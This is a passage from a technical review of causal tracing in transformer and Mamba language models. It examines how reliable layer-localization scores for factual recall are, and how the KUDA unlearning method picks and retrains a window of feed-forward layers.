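They then ran a knockout test in the style of Geva and Bastings. They set the outputs of five consecutive attention or feed-forward layers to zero at the last subject token, and counted how many of the model's top 50 next tokens were still close in meaning to words from Wikipedia text about the subject. Knocking out early attention layers substantially reduced this count in most of the Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, even though early feed-forward layers had dominated Llama-3.2-3B's restoration scores.

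Blocking five attention layers may cut off routes that information could still take when only one layer is blocked. But it may also prevent the model from putting the subject's name together. A model that can't combine "Michael" with "Jordan" won't produce words about basketball, wherever it stores them. Early attention clearly matters for recall in Qwen, but these tests don't show that it stores the facts. Choe and colleagues don't settle what causes the difference, but they consider the way each model splits names into tokens as one possible cause.

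Two recent unlearning papers used causal tracing on newer models to choose layers. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B with the 1,000 prompts from the GPT-2 XL study. In each model, the strongest feed-forward effects were in consecutive layers. In both Llama models, the effect at the last subject token peaked near the first layer, and in Llama-3.2-3B scores were high in roughly layers 0 to 10.

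The feed-forward scores at the last token of the prompt peaked in the middle layers of the Llama models instead. The same set of traces can therefore point to two different groups of layers, depending on the token. Lin and colleagues chose the middle group because editing the bottom layers had damaged the models' general abilities.

Fang and colleagues average over all token positions instead of choosing one. In the model they used to compare layer choices, presumably Zephyr-7B-Beta, feed-forward layers dominate in layers 3 to 9, with the highest scores in layers 3 to 6. Attention dominates in layers 14 to 20. Some feed-forward layers in the transition between these zones, especially 10 to 12, can still score highly.

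The table puts the main results side by side. The layer ranges are only roughly comparable, since the studies combine tokens and layers differently.

| Model | Layers | High feed-forward scores | High attention scores | Traced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13–22, last subject token | 28–37, last prompt token | Meng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | early layers, last subject token | mainly the fourth layer, last subject token | Choe and colleagues |
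| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0–10, last subject token | later layers, last prompt token | Lin and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 32 | 3–9, all tokens | 14–20, all tokens | Fang and colleagues |

The feed-forward band runs from about 27% to 48% of total depth in GPT-2 XL, from 0% to 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from about 9% to 31% in Zephyr, so layer numbers from one model can't be relied on in another. The word "middle" is also unreliable, because Meng and colleagues use it for the band in GPT-2 XL, while Choe and colleagues describe the same model's important feed-forward layers as "early".

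### How much of the pattern comes from the architecture?

Causal tracing points to lower layers partly because of how a transformer works. A feed-forward output at the subject token can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer's feed-forward output, so that output has exactly zero effect at any token before the final one. Just below the last layer, few layers remain that could carry the information.

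The extreme case is a toy model in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial network of facts. Nishi and colleagues traced 100 prompts and found a higher score at the last subject token for the first feed-forward layer than for the second, which they regard as agreeing with the findings in GPT-2 XL. But the relation comes after the subject in their prompts, so the second layer's output at the subject could not have reached the answer, and the result would have been the same wherever the model stored its facts.

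This means that a low score in the top layers is weak evidence about what their weights contain. A high layer might hold information that the model uses at the last token, or in other kinds of text, and still score close to zero at the subject. The same point can't explain why the peak in a 48-layer model is near layer 17 rather than, say, layer 30.

Unlike a transformer, Mamba has neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers. It is a recurrent language model that carries information from token to token in a running state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced the 2.8-billion-parameter version on 400 facts. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with another one, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, so that the model's answer changed from basketball to soccer. They also divided each indirect effect by the total effect,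 so 1 means full recovery.

Mamba had the same early and late sites. Up to layer 46, restoring a hidden state had a strong effect only at the last subject token. Above that layer, the effect at the last prompt token jumped to 1. The component that moves information between tokens was important only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component in Mamba with strong effects only at the early site, as the feed-forward layers had in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

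So the two sites can exist without feed-forward layers, which makes sense for any model that processes text from left to right. Information about the subject enters at the subject's tokens and has to reach the end of the prompt by the time the model answers. The evidence that feed-forward layers are responsible for the early site's effect in transformers comes from the separate module scores and the severing experiments.

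## How far can the tracing scores be trusted?

Little of the pattern in GPT-2 XL is due to chance. Meng and colleagues put 95% confidence intervals around their averages, and the peaks at both sites stood out clearly from the other layers, so more prompts would add little certainty. The larger doubts are about how researchers damage the input, how they score the answer, how many layers they restore together, and what a successful restoration shows.

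Scores for a single fact are much less stable than the averages. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where models hold facts, reports traces for three wordings of one fact, each with the answer "Paris". The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The peak moved by up to eight layers between wordings, though this is only one fact.

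### Noise or another subject

Researchers can hide the subject by adding noise or by swapping it for a similar one. For example, they can replace "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", then restore activations saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, and restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token.

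The scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the highest score with noise was two to five times the highest score with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data, and so disrupts parts of the model that have nothing to do with the subject's identity. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and certain attention heads copy the name across. On intact sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" instead, just as strongly. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the earlier heads that direct them brought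 back the model's full preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

So noise can damage more than the information it is meant to corrupt. But this doesn't explain why noise gave higher scores in factual recall, because the extra damage made restoration less effective in the sentence task.

A likelier explanation is that a swap leaves more of the information intact than noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals. A layer that adds only this shared information has the same output for both prompts, so restoring it changes nothing. Noise destroys the shared information too, so a restored layer has more to repair. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), using prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Comparing the two prompts reveals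 components that distinguish the politicians, but not those that make the answer a country.

If that is right, the two methods measure different things, and neither is simply wrong. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. Sen Sharma and colleagues, who swapped subjects in their Mamba study, still found strong feed-forward effects at the subject in the transformer Pythia-2.8b.

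Meng and colleagues had also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and noise spread evenly over three standard deviations on either side of zero. Both produced usable traces, though with smaller effects, and the researchers describe the method as robust to different noise settings. But all of these checks replace one kind of noise with another, so they don't test how noise compares with a real subject.

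Tracing is also sensitive to the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original setting, the model can still produce the right answer. This is one reason they recommend using real prompts instead of noise.

### Probability or logits

A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Causal tracing normally measures the probability of the right answer. The alternative is the logit difference (LD), which compares the right answer with a chosen rival:

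LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

Zhang and Nanda express the recovery as a share of what the damage removed, so that 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_restored − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The choice of measure changes which tokens look important. They added up the feed-forward effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

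| Damage | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When tracing corrupts the input with noise and measures the effect by logit difference, the middle tokens of the subject's name matter more than the last one. This weakens the claim, based on probabilities, that recall happens specifically at the end of the name.

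Measuring effects in probability makes strong sites look stronger, because probability doesn't rise evenly with the logits. Suppose restoring a layer multiplies the odds of the right answer by seven. If the odds start at 1 to 49, one such step takes them to 1 to 7 and a second takes them to 1 to 1, so the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.125 and then to 0.50. The first step adds 10.5 percentage points and the second adds 37.5, although both raise the answer's logit by the same amount relative to the other tokens.

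A probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide layers that make the right answer less likely. In the sentence task, Zhang and Nanda missed an attention head known to harm the model's performance, because the swap had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03. Restoring the head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The same can happen with any fact whose answer becomes very unlikely in the corrupted run.

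For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability, and swapped subjects over noise wherever suitable pairs exist. Fang and colleagues use noise and probability for KUDA, as in the original method. Switching only the measure to logit difference would be awkward, because it requires a rival answer and a noised prompt doesn't supply one. In their noise experiments, Zhang and Nanda had to take the rival answer from the matching swapped prompt.

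### Restoring layers together or one at a time

Restoring a window of ten layers at once makes weak effects visible, but it also changes what the scores measure. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each feed-forward output separately and adding up the scores of neighbouring layers. The two methods would agree if the layers acted independently and the measure were linear.

With noise as the damage and probability as the measure, restoring a window of layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. The excess was typically at least 20% across the other combinations of damage, measure and window size. The single-layer scores had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

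If the ratio of 1.59 roughly held for the original peak of 6.6 percentage points, the ten layers' separate effects would add up to about 4.2 points, or 0.4 points each. Differences between neighbouring layers would be even smaller. Researchers therefore keep using the window. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which traces models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, also restores ten layers because restoring just one has too little effect.

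Some of the excess arises because multiplying the odds by the same factor doesn't always raise the probability by the same amount. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.02, and restoring either of two layers multiplies its odds by seven. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.105, so the two separate effects add up to 0.21. Restoring both raises it by 0.48, more than twice that sum, even though the layers act independently.

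The excess also appeared with logit difference, so the layers probably interact. Zhang and Nanda suggest two ways this could happen. Restoring only one layer leaves the next few layers adding corrupted outputs at that position, whereas restoring several layers together replaces those outputs too. Or several layers may together carry out a step that none of them could manage alone.

A window can also put the peak in the wrong place. Suppose only layers 14 and 19 matter, and only when both are clean. A ten-layer window contains both only when its centre is anywhere from layer 14 to layer 18. The plot would then show a block of high scores centred on layer 16, even though layer 16 contributes nothing.

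High scores in the first few layers may be misleading for a different reason. Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL but set them aside, because the first feed-forward layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task. The peaks near the first layer in some Llama models could have a similar cause, in which case they would be weak evidence that those layers store facts.

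### When effects do not add up

Interactions matter even if researchers trace every layer separately, because anyone who wants to change several layers has to choose a set. The table gives invented probabilities of the right answer for two pairs of layers:

| | Complementary pair | Overlapping pair |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First layer restored | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Second layer restored | 0.13 | 0.42 |
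| Both restored | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Sum of separate effects | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Joint effect | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Interaction** | **+0.25** | **−0.27** |

The interaction is the joint effect of restoring both layers in a pair minus the sum of their separate effects. The overlapping pair looks more than twelve times as important as the complementary pair when layers are restored one at a time, but the two pairs have almost the same effect when both layers in each are restored together.

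Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured this quantity for pairs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small. They used the gender-bias sentences of Vig and colleagues and the same ratio-based measure. Unlike causal tracing, their experiment inserted activations from an altered prompt into a normal run. The interactions ranged from about −37 to +11 on this scale.

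Using ratios creates some interaction by itself. If two layers each double the ratio and together quadruple it, each layer scores 1 but the pair scores 3. This can explain positive interactions, but not negative ones between layers that both raise the ratio.

They also tested 200 facts from CounterFact. For these, they inserted activations from a noised prompt into a normal run and treated each number in the feed-forward outputs as a separate component. In DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, the 10% of components with the highest individual scores had a joint effect of 25.0. An algorithm that searched for a large joint effect found a set within the same size limit that scored 286.3. Taking the top 15% by individual score instead of the top 10% lowered the joint effect slightly, to 22.5.

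The size of the gap means little, because a ratio can be enormous when its denominator is close to zero. But the drop from 25.0 to 22.5 shows that adding high-scoring components doesn't always increase the joint effect, so individual scores are a poor guide to which components matter most as a group. The experiment didn't compare runs of whole layers, where the problem may be smaller.

Mixing activations from two runs can by itself cause interactions, because the result may be a state that ordinary text never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for the simple case of replacing one number in an activation with the value from another. Suppose all natural activations lie within 1 of the origin, as (0.8, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8) do. Combining the first number of the first point with the second number of the second gives (0.8,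 0.8), which is 1.13 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range. Causal tracing replaces a module's whole output, but the model then adds that clean output to a corrupted hidden state, which can have the same result.

Stronger noise probably makes this worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interaction effects grow with the distance between clean and patched activations. Researchers need strong noise to get a measurable total effect, so they can't avoid the problem by turning the noise down.

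### Enough in a damaged run, needed in a normal one

Even a perfectly accurate score would answer only one question. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. Whether the model needs that activation in normal use is a separate matter, which researchers test by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits that the answers can be opposite. Let A and B be two components that feed into the model's answer:

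| How the model uses A and B | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| It requires both | The answer stays lost | The answer disappears |

If restoring either of two components is enough to recover a fact, causal tracing gives both a high score, even though the model could lose one and still recall it. If the model needs both, tracing them one at a time gives both a low score.

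Real models do have something like the first arrangement. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in Chinchilla 7B. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, the effect of another attention layer grew and made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

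Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads and tested the models on general training text. The amount of compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components are active all the time, not only when other parts fail. They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They weakened the signal from these core neurons in steps and then reversed it, rather than deleting the neurons.

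Later components mostly responded in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 that the core neurons could influence, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable response. Deleting a core neuron therefore reduces opposition that was already present, and this looks like repair. If factual recall works the same way, the opposing components should also counteract a clean activation that tracing restores, and the score would understate how much the activation contributes.

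The severing experiment in GPT-2 XL comes closer to testing necessity, but it still uses a corrupted run. The knockout tests by Geva, Bastings and colleagues and by Choe and colleagues are more direct because they use an intact prompt.

A restored layer's score can also reflect work done by earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings the answer back, even though the model needs the head to produce it, because the neuron's saved value already includes the head's work. In the same way, the clean feed-forward output of layer 17 depends on everything that layers 0 to 16 did to the clean input.

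The word "sufficient" overstates most results. Restoring even the best window in GPT-2 XL recovered, on average, only about a third of the probability that the noise removed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that split each feed-forward layer into many smaller "experts" and use only a few per token. In the Qwen3 model, restoration made the right answer more likely and moved it up the ranking, but never made it the top prediction. The paper states that its results do not identify where knowledge is stored. Hase and colleagues similarly interpret tracing as showing only which representations contain information about the answer while the model runs.

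### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

Standard causal tracing damages only the subject, but the results can depend on which words researchers damage. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads when they altered the second "John". When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most versions of the method found all three.

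For facts, the choice of which words to corrupt also forces some scores to be zero. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", noise on the subject leaves the relation words "is in downtown" intact. A layer that processes only the relation therefore has the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, and its score is zero however important it is. Noise on "is in downtown" can't affect the earlier word "Needle", so every score there is zero, even if the model retrieves the city there.

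Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL with noise added to the relation. The average effect across layers was 2.23 percentage points at the last relation token, which was also the last token of the prompt, and no more than 0.06 anywhere else. The active feed-forward layers ranged from early to middle-late, a much wider band than at the subject. The result was similar in GPT-J, with 3.15 points at the last relation token. In Llama-2 the figure was only 0.06 points, too small to support much of a conclusion.

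A high score at the last token isn't surprising, as with the late site in subject tracing, so Liu and colleagues also looked at what the layers add. They converted the hidden state at that token into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 were plausible answers for the relation, such as names of languages for a question about someone's mother tongue. The share of plausible answers rose until about layer 36 of 48, and blocking feed-forward layers reduced it much more than blocking attention did. This suggests that feed-forward layers near the end of the prompt help narrow down the kind of answer, a role that subject tracing can easily miss.

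Other studies of the relation disagree about which layers matter. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) reports significant effects in the early layers of GPT-2 XL at the noised relation tokens. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024) links relations to higher feed-forward layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers, and concludes that tracing from one perspective can't establish where a model stores knowledge. Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, chose layer 5, but they asked the model to name the relation between two things rather than complete a fact.

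These results are consistent with the band that subject tracing found in GPT-2 XL, but they mean that the band describes how the model handles the subject's identity, which is only part of recalling a fact. This matters for KUDA because its layer score averages over every token position. Adding noise to the relation instead of the subject would move much of the measured effect to the end of the prompt, and could well give different layers the highest scores.

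## How does a sliding window turn the scores into layers to update?

KUDA's tracing step gives each feed-forward layer a causal effect (CE) score. To choose a few layers to change, Fang and colleagues run a short search that returns a block of consecutive layers near the middle of the high-scoring group, rather than simply taking the highest-scoring layers. In Zephyr-7B-Beta, only one of the four layers the search returns is among the four with the highest scores.

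This block is the selection window. It is separate from the restoration window of causal tracing, which is the run of layers that researchers restore together to get one score. The selection window is applied once all the scores exist, and it marks the layers whose weights KUDA will update. The two windows are easy to confuse because Meng and colleagues restore ten layers at a time and KUDA shortlists ten layers, but the two numbers are unrelated.

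### The search step by step

The search takes as inputs the CE scores, the number of candidates N, and the window length s. Fang and colleagues set N = 10 and s = 4.

1. Rank the feed-forward layers by CE and keep the N highest. These are the candidates.
2. Sort the candidates by depth, from the one nearest the input to the one nearest the output.
3. Start at the median candidate, which is number ⌈(N + 1)/2⌉ in the sorted list (the brackets mean rounding up). Ten candidates have no single middle one, and the formula gives the sixth, the deeper of the middle two.
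4. Build a window of s consecutive layers around that candidate. If the candidate is layer j and p = ⌈s/2⌉, the window runs from layer j − p + 1 to layer j + s − p. With s = 4, that is one layer before the candidate, the candidate itself, and two layers after it.
5. Calculate the hit ratio, which is the share of layers in the window that are candidates:

   hit ratio = (number of candidates in the window) / s

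6. If the hit ratio is above 0.5, return this window and stop. Otherwise, move to the next deeper candidate and go back to step 4.
7. If no candidate passes, return the window around the median candidate anyway.

With N = 10, the search examines at most five windows. KUDA then updates every layer in the window the search returns, including any that were not on the shortlist.

### A compact group and a scattered one

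Suppose the ten highest scores belong to layers 2 to 11. The sixth candidate is layer 7, so the first window covers layers 6 to 9. All four are candidates, so the hit ratio is 1 and the search stops immediately.

Layers 6 to 9 are also the layers Fang and colleagues select for Zephyr-7B-Beta. The actual candidates could differ from layers 2 to 11, because the search starts from the same window whenever layer 7 is a candidate with five other candidates shallower than it (nearer the input) and four deeper.

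The search behaves differently when the high scores are scattered. Suppose the candidates are layers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12, 18, 19, 20 and 21. The sixth candidate, layer 12, has no others near it. The table shows what happens at layer 12 and at the next candidate, along with two windows that the search never examines.

| Centre | Window | Candidates in the window | Hit ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
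| 3 | 2–5 | 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | not examined |
| 12 | 11–14 | 12 | 0.25 | rejected |
| 18 | 17–20 | 18, 19, 20 | 0.75 | accepted |
| 19 | 18–21 | 18, 19, 20, 21 | 1 | not examined |

The search returns layers 17 to 20 because it stops at the first acceptable window. One more step would have found a window made up entirely of candidates. The search also never reaches layers 2 to 5, which have the same hit ratio as the accepted window, because it never moves towards the input.

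So a single isolated candidate in the middle of the list can move the choice from one end of the model to the other. If layer 4 replaced layer 12 in the shortlist, the sixth candidate would be layer 6. Its window, layers 5 to 8, contains only two candidates and fails, so the search would still move to layer 18. If layers 4 and 7 replaced layers 12 and 21, the sixth candidate would again be layer 6, but its window would contain three candidates, layers 5, 6 and 7, and would pass. With two of the ten candidates changed, the search would choose layers 5 to 8 instead of 17 to 20.

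Choosing the deep layers could be a mistake. Fang and colleagues put Zephyr's attention-dominated zone at layers 15 to 18, so in a model with a similar layout, two of the four selected layers, 17 and 18, would be ones that KUDA is not supposed to update. The search doesn't prevent this because it doesn't use the attention scores.

The returned window usually passes the hit-ratio test, but some sets of candidates have no window that does. If the candidates are the even-numbered layers from 2 to 20, no window of four contains more than two of them. The search fails at layers 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, then falls back on the window around layer 12. KUDA would therefore update layers 11 to 14, even though 11 and 13 are not candidates.

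### Ranks instead of scores

The search doesn't use the scores after the top ten layers are shortlisted. A layer with ten times the CE of any other counts the same as the one ranked tenth.

Earlier methods of choosing several layers relied more directly on the traces. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once by changing a range of feed-forward layers. They traced GPT-J first with its feed-forward layers intact and then with them severed. The gap between the two results was large but shrank after layer 8. They took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range and edited all six, without a search rule.

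Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, adapted MEMIT to judgments such as whether sunglasses block the sun. They say MEMIT usually edits five layers ending at the one with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) in the severed trace, and object that this considers only the last layer's score. They propose instead the window with the highest moving average of AIE. They also considered windows shifted by one layer, with lengths of three and five, and made the final choice among these windows by testing edits on validation data.

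In Fang and colleagues' results for Zephyr, the two approaches lead to different layers. The highest feed-forward scores are in layers 3 to 6, so a four-layer moving average would also peak there. KUDA's search returns layers 6 to 9, which share only layer 6 with that window. Fang and colleagues report that updating layers 3 to 6 failed to remove the knowledge and badly damaged the model. The moving average makes fuller use of the scores, but it would have led to the worse window in this case.

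One can reasonably argue for ignoring the sizes of the scores. Causal tracing measures effects in probability, which exaggerates strong sites, and a moving average treats the scores of separate layers as if they added up to their joint effect, which they don't. But if a layer's CE measured how much knowledge it stores, the highest scores should be the best guide to which layers to update, and in Zephyr they are not.

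Because the search discards the scores, the cut-off N can change which layers it returns. With N = 4, Zephyr's candidates would be layers 3 to 6. The median formula would pick the third of these, layer 5, and the search would return layers 4 to 7. With N = 10, it returns layers 6 to 9. The peak lies towards the shallow end of the high-scoring group, so a longer shortlist adds more layers on the deep side and moves the median away from the peak.

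A poor choice of N may do only limited damage in this model, since Fang and colleagues found that windows anywhere in layers 4 to 9 worked fairly well. The workable range could be narrower in another model.

A small change at the edge of the shortlist can also move the window. If layers 2 to 11 are the candidates and layer 12 overtakes layer 2, the sixth candidate changes from layer 7 to layer 8 and the window becomes layers 7 to 10, even though neither layer 2 nor layer 12 is updated in either case. If layer 13 replaces layer 11 instead, the window doesn't move, because the same number of candidates lie on each side of layer 7. The median therefore protects the choice from swaps within one side of the group, but not from swaps that shift the balance between the sides.

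### How much does the hit ratio filter out?

In a four-layer window, the possible hit ratios are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The ratio has to exceed 0.5, so the window needs at least three candidates. Any threshold from 0.5 up to just below 0.75 would give the same results, but changing "above 0.5" to "at least 0.5" would let windows with two candidates pass.

The window length affects how strict the test is. KUDA's window of four needs three candidates (75%), which is stricter than a window of three, which needs two (67%), or a window of five, which needs three (60%). A window of four also extends one layer further towards the output than towards the input, while a window with an odd number of layers is symmetrical around its centre.

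A passing window is still only weak evidence that the high scores cluster in a real group of layers. If ten of a model's 32 layers were picked at random, the first window would pass about 22% of the time, and the search would find an acceptable window somewhere about 47% of the time. A hit ratio of 1 on the first try is better evidence of a group, but it isn't evidence that the group stores facts.

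The search also has fixed limits that don't depend on the scores:

- It can't return any of the model's first four layers. The sixth candidate is at best the model's sixth layer, and its window starts one layer earlier.
- It can't accept the window around the deepest candidate. The two layers after that candidate are not on the shortlist, so its window contains at most two hits.

The first limit matters most for models like the two Llama models that Lin and colleagues traced, where the feed-forward effect at the last subject token peaks near the first layer. KUDA would skip that peak however high it was. This may be sensible, since high scores in the first few layers can reflect processing that the model needs for every task. But the search excludes these layers because of their position, without measuring what they do.

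### How the restoration window affects the search

KUDA's paper does not specify whether it restores feed-forward outputs one at a time or ten at a time, and this affects what the hit ratio can test. If it restores ten at a time, the highest-scoring layers will tend to be consecutive, and almost any consecutive run of layers passes the test. The hit ratio would then mostly show that the restoration window had smoothed the scores.

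Suppose again that only layer 17 matters, so that restoring ten layers at a time gives high scores to layers 12 to 21. The search starts at the sixth of these ten candidates, layer 17, and returns layers 16 to 19. Starting at the median does find the right layer, but the hit ratio is 1 even though the other three selected layers contribute nothing.

If KUDA restores one output at a time, the scores are not smoothed in this way, but they are so small that random variation could easily decide which layers fill the last places on the shortlist. That would make scattered candidates, and long jumps like those in the second invented case, more likely.

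### Why the rule has this shape

Fang and colleagues start in the middle of the zone where feed-forward layers dominate because they consider both ends unsuitable. They believe the first layers handle generic features that many tasks share, so changing them harms the model without targeting particular knowledge. The last layers lead into the zone where attention dominates. In Zephyr, they place this transition at layers 10 to 15, and they report that updating transition layers can severely damage the model even where the feed-forward scores are still high.

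This justifies starting at the median, but when the first window fails, the search moves deeper, towards the layers that Fang and colleagues warn against. They explain why the search should avoid the shallow layers, but moving deeper is safe only if the first window rarely fails. Also, the median is the middle of the feed-forward zone only when the candidates form a single group. In the scattered case, the median was layer 12, which belonged to neither group.

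They chose consecutive layers because, they argue, updating a continuous block changes the model's hidden states in a unified way, whereas skipping layers may disrupt them. Consecutive layers had only a slight measured advantage. Some selections with gaps removed a little more of the target knowledge, but often reduced the model's general performance. MEMIT also spreads its edits over a continuous range, but for a different reason. Dividing the change evenly between layers keeps each layer's share small, which earlier work had linked to more robust edits.

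Other unlearning methods don't have this requirement. *FIT to Forget* (2026) measures how the loss changes when each layer's output is set to zero, then updates the highest-scoring layers wherever they are. It updates a set percentage of the model's layers, whereas KUDA uses ten candidates and four layers for every model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) ranks layers by how strongly their gradients respond to the forget set compared with the retain set. It starts with a small group and adds the next-ranked layers until it meets a stopping criterion. Both methods rank layers using the data to be forgotten, while KUDA uses general facts.

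Fang and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.5 with a majority principle. Most layers in the window should contribute strongly to recall, so that an isolated high score can't determine the choice. In the second invented case, the test prevents this by rejecting the window around layer 12. It doesn't determine where the search goes next, except that the next window chosen must also have a majority of strongly contributing layers.

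The settings N = 10 and s = 4 have the least support. Fang and colleagues give no theoretical reason for them and report no comparison with other values, although they do compare settings for the strength of forgetting and the protection of retained knowledge. A longer window would change more weights, and a shorter one would leave more of the high-scoring group untouched, so the choice of four layers affects the strength of the intervention as well as its location.

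Fang and colleagues based their preference for middle and consecutive layers on unlearning trials, which they describe as an empirical investigation. They tried different groups of layers and designed a rule that favours the ones that worked. This is a legitimate way to develop a method, but it means that the good results for layers 6 to 9 in Zephyr can't independently confirm the rule. A fair test would be to apply the same rule to a model that wasn't used to design it, and compare the selected window with all the others.

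Such a comparison would be practical, because a 32-layer model has only 29 windows of four consecutive layers. One pass of KUDA's updates takes about six minutes on Zephyr, so one pass for every window would take roughly three hours, plus the time to prepare and evaluate each one. Tracing Zephyr took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For a model of this size, tracing therefore saves only a modest amount of time over trying every window, unless each window needs its own tuning. It does reduce the number of windows to consider, and Fang and colleagues credit it with greatly narrowing the search for layers.

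## What is changed in the chosen layers, and is the knowledge removed?

After the search selects four layers, KUDA retrains the feed-forward output matrix in each one so that the model's hidden states on forget-set text point in a new direction. This lowers three models' accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to near chance and modestly reduces their general ability. It is much less clear that the knowledge is gone, because most of the weights that could hold it never change, and some further training reverses most of the effect of closely related methods.

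### The forgetting loss

Qiu and colleagues sort unlearning losses by whether they act on the text a model produces, its next-token probabilities, or its internal activations. KUDA and RMU both act on activations. RMU pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a random target, while KUDA pushes them away from their original direction without setting a target.

Let h be the hidden state after the last layer of the selection window (layer 9 in Zephyr-7B-Beta), and let h₀ be the hidden state at the same place in the original model. Fang and colleagues compare the two by their cosine similarity:

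d = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The forgetting loss is

L_f = −(2/β) × average of log σ(β(1 − d))

where the average runs over the forget set and σ is now the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training reduces this loss by lowering d.

The setting β determines how soon the pressure eases off. The slope of the loss with respect to d is 2σ(−β(1 − d)), which has these values:

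| Cosine similarity d | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (right angles) | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| −1 (opposite) | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

With β = 2, the pressure falls to about a quarter by the time the vectors are at right angles. With β = 0.1 it hardly weakens, so smaller values of β should cause stronger forgetting, and they did in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The loss keeps decreasing as the similarity drops below 0 and reaches its minimum only at −1, although they describe the aim as taking the similarity from 1 to 0.

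The loss applies to the whole hidden state, not just to the part that carries a fact. In Zephyr, the hidden state after layer 9 is

h(9) = h(5) + [a(6) + … + a(9)] + [m(6) + … + m(9)]

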